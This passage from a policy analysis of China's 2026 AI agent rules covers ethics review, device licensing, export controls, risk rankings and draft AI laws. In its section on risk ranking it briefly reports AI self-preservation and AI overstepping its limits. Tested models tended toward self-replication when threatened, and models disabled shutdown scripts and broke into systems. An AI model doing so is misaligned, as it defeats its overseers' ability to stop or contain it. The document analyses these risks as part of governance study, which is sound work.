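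The laboratory model benefits least from the Opinions. Their safety principle covers research and development as well as use, but their tiers depend on where people use an agent. The Opinions also list scientific research among the applications the government wants to encourage, so a company could present a model that designs experiments as the kind of agent the policy favors.

The Opinions also call for coordination with AI ethics review, so the three bodies evidently did not intend their policy to replace it. An agent for a chemical plant could go through ethics review before development, and a regulator could test it before use. The two checks together would cover much more than either alone.

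### What changed in autumn 2026

The newest rule on agents, a notice the industry ministry published on 6 November 2026, applies to phones, tablets and wearable devices that come with an agent installed. According to 每日经济新闻's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026), manufacturers must check how the agent works with the device during the tests for a network access license. They must also assess the risk of fraud. If a licensed device changes significantly, the manufacturer must report the change and have the device tested as required.

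Xinhua's *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026) adds that online updates to devices already in use need a plan, an expert assessment and a consultation before they reach users. If a manufacturer wanted to replace the model behind its phone's agent with a much more capable one, experts would have to assess the update first. Under the ethics measures, an outside panel would see the upgrade only if the company's own committee recognized it as a major change in risk.

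This is the most practical control on changes in any of the new rules, and the license makes it enforceable. But an agent that orders taxis is very different from one that runs a chemical plant, and the reported requirements cover things like permissions and data security, not resistance to shutdown. A similar rule for agents in industry or AI laboratories would be a serious rival to the ethics review.

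On 4 November, 20 organizations, including Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, also published a voluntary pact on agents. 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026) lists its eight commitments, which include better security and governance but also faster adoption by industry. The signatories say they will accept supervision by industry bodies and the public. Such supervision is useful only where outsiders can see what the companies do, which excludes work inside laboratories.

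Export controls that China proposed on 16 October might matter more. They would cover 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would apply when a company deploys a model containing restricted technology overseas, but not when foreigners use the model over the internet. A week later, a social media account affiliated with state television reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

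Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, anyone can copy them and the company cannot recall them. The last chance to keep a dangerous model under control is therefore a check before open release, which the generative AI measures do not provide. The export proposal could add such a check, but its purpose is to protect technology that China considers important for national security and its rivalry with the United States. Officials could therefore approve a model that resists shutdown, or block a harmless one because it contains valuable technology.

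### How officials rank the risk

How officials use these powers will depend partly on how serious they think the danger is. CAICT, the state institute preparing an ethics service center, has given the most explicit ranking. In a November 2025 report, it suggested setting priorities by the severity of a harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology.

According to Concordia AI, the institute gave high priority to serious risks that current systems already pose. It gave medium priority to data leaks by chatbots in certain industries, because they are likely but less harmful. The medium-to-low rating for loss of control applied to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The institute considered the possible harm very severe, but gave the lower rating because the likelihood is low and the technology is immature. It also called for long-term monitoring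 and technical preparation.

This method suits harms that a government can correct after they appear. For example, a regulator that waits until data leaks are common can still reduce them. If loss of control cannot be reversed, the method suits it less well, because by the time it was likely enough to rank highly, there might be little time left to write and test rules.

The evidence on likelihood has also changed. Before the institute's report, researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory had tested 21 models in situations where copying themselves might seem useful, such as a threatened cut in their computing resources. More than half showed a tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication. The tests were artificial and did not show that the models could escape. But by September 2026, TC260 was describing models that had disabled shutdown scripts and broken into real systems,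 so the same ranking would be hard to justify today.

Some Chinese experts remain skeptical. Geopolitechs reports that many of them think the American scenarios assume unlimited resources and permissions, when people can limit an agent's computing power, spending and access, or shut it down. These limits do make escape much harder, but they have to work, and in Anthropic's incidents they did not.

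Others treat a lack of control as an obstacle to business. In Xinhua's *智能体加速落地，“数字员工”走进千行百业* (2026), Zhong Xinlong of a research institute under the industry ministry says that uncontrolled behavior, privacy leaks and unauthorized actions are among the risks holding back wider use of agents. The article reports that 40.3 percent of Chinese companies had adopted agents by the first half of 2026, up from 17.3 percent at the end of 2024. A company that loses money when its agent misbehaves has a reason to want better control, whether or not it is concerned about human extinction.

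The political leadership has also become more direct, with Xi saying in July that AI should always remain under human control. But The Straits Times reports that in September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models could also seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. Chinese ethics review has no power over models that American companies develop in the United States.

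Sheehan and Singer found that control of politically sensitive content had driven China's binding AI rules so far, and they did not expect this to change. The 2026 rules mostly support their view. Officials have made binding rules on chatbots for children and phones with AI agents, while their clearest statements about loss of control are still in voluntary documents.

### What an AI law could add

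A national law could address loss of control, as the framework does, and enforce its rules through licenses and large fines, which the 2023 Measures could not create. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' draft would require a permit for the laboratory model if that model were on the draft's list of risky AI.

Zhou Hui, who led that draft, has gone further. In an essay that Concordia AI summarizes, Zhou argues that the State Council should be able to temporarily suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI technologies. Zhou calls this a legal "safety valve" and wants strict conditions to keep officials from abusing it. The State Council could stop every company working on the same technology, whereas an ethics committee can suspend only the projects it reviews. This wider reach would matter if the danger came from a method that several laboratories were using.

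The other proposals are less specific. The scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law want safety standards, early warnings and emergency procedures for extreme risks, including loss of control. The Nanjing University draft is only 13 pages long and leaves most details to later regulations. Its list of high-risk activities includes those that affect people's lives and safety and those in critical infrastructure. The list would probably cover the valve agent, but the draft does not specify what a developer would have to prove about control.

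Concordia AI's accounts of these three proposals from spring 2026 do not mention a wider role for ethics review. A permit system might even reduce the current role of ethics review, because a permit could trigger the existing waiver of expert re-review. The permit office could then become the main outside check, and the ethics committee would go back to being an internal one. This would be an improvement if the office had engineers who could test the system, but not if it relied on the committee's approval.

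The timetable for an AI law is still uncertain, though the government has begun to sound more eager. 陈磊 (2026), in *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置*, quotes the State Council's 2026 legislative plan, which calls for faster work on a comprehensive law for the "healthy development" of AI. The national legislature's plan for the same year is more cautious. It assigns research and drafting to the bodies concerned but sets no date for considering a bill.

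On 3 November 2026, a deputy director of the National Development and Reform Commission's high-technology department spoke at a commission press conference. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (覃建行, 2026) reported afterward that China would speed up basic and comprehensive AI legislation but still had no national law devoted to AI. The article's keywords include a Zhejiang University version of such a law, so there are probably at least four expert drafts by now.

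Cities and provinces may act sooner. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state magazine 瞭望, describes local AI legislation as a trial that could prepare for more forward-looking national rules on AI safety. A city could also use a local regulation to fine a company that develops a highly autonomous system without expert re-review, if the fine were consistent with national law. But the regulation would apply only in that city, and a company with a laboratory model could move its work to another city.
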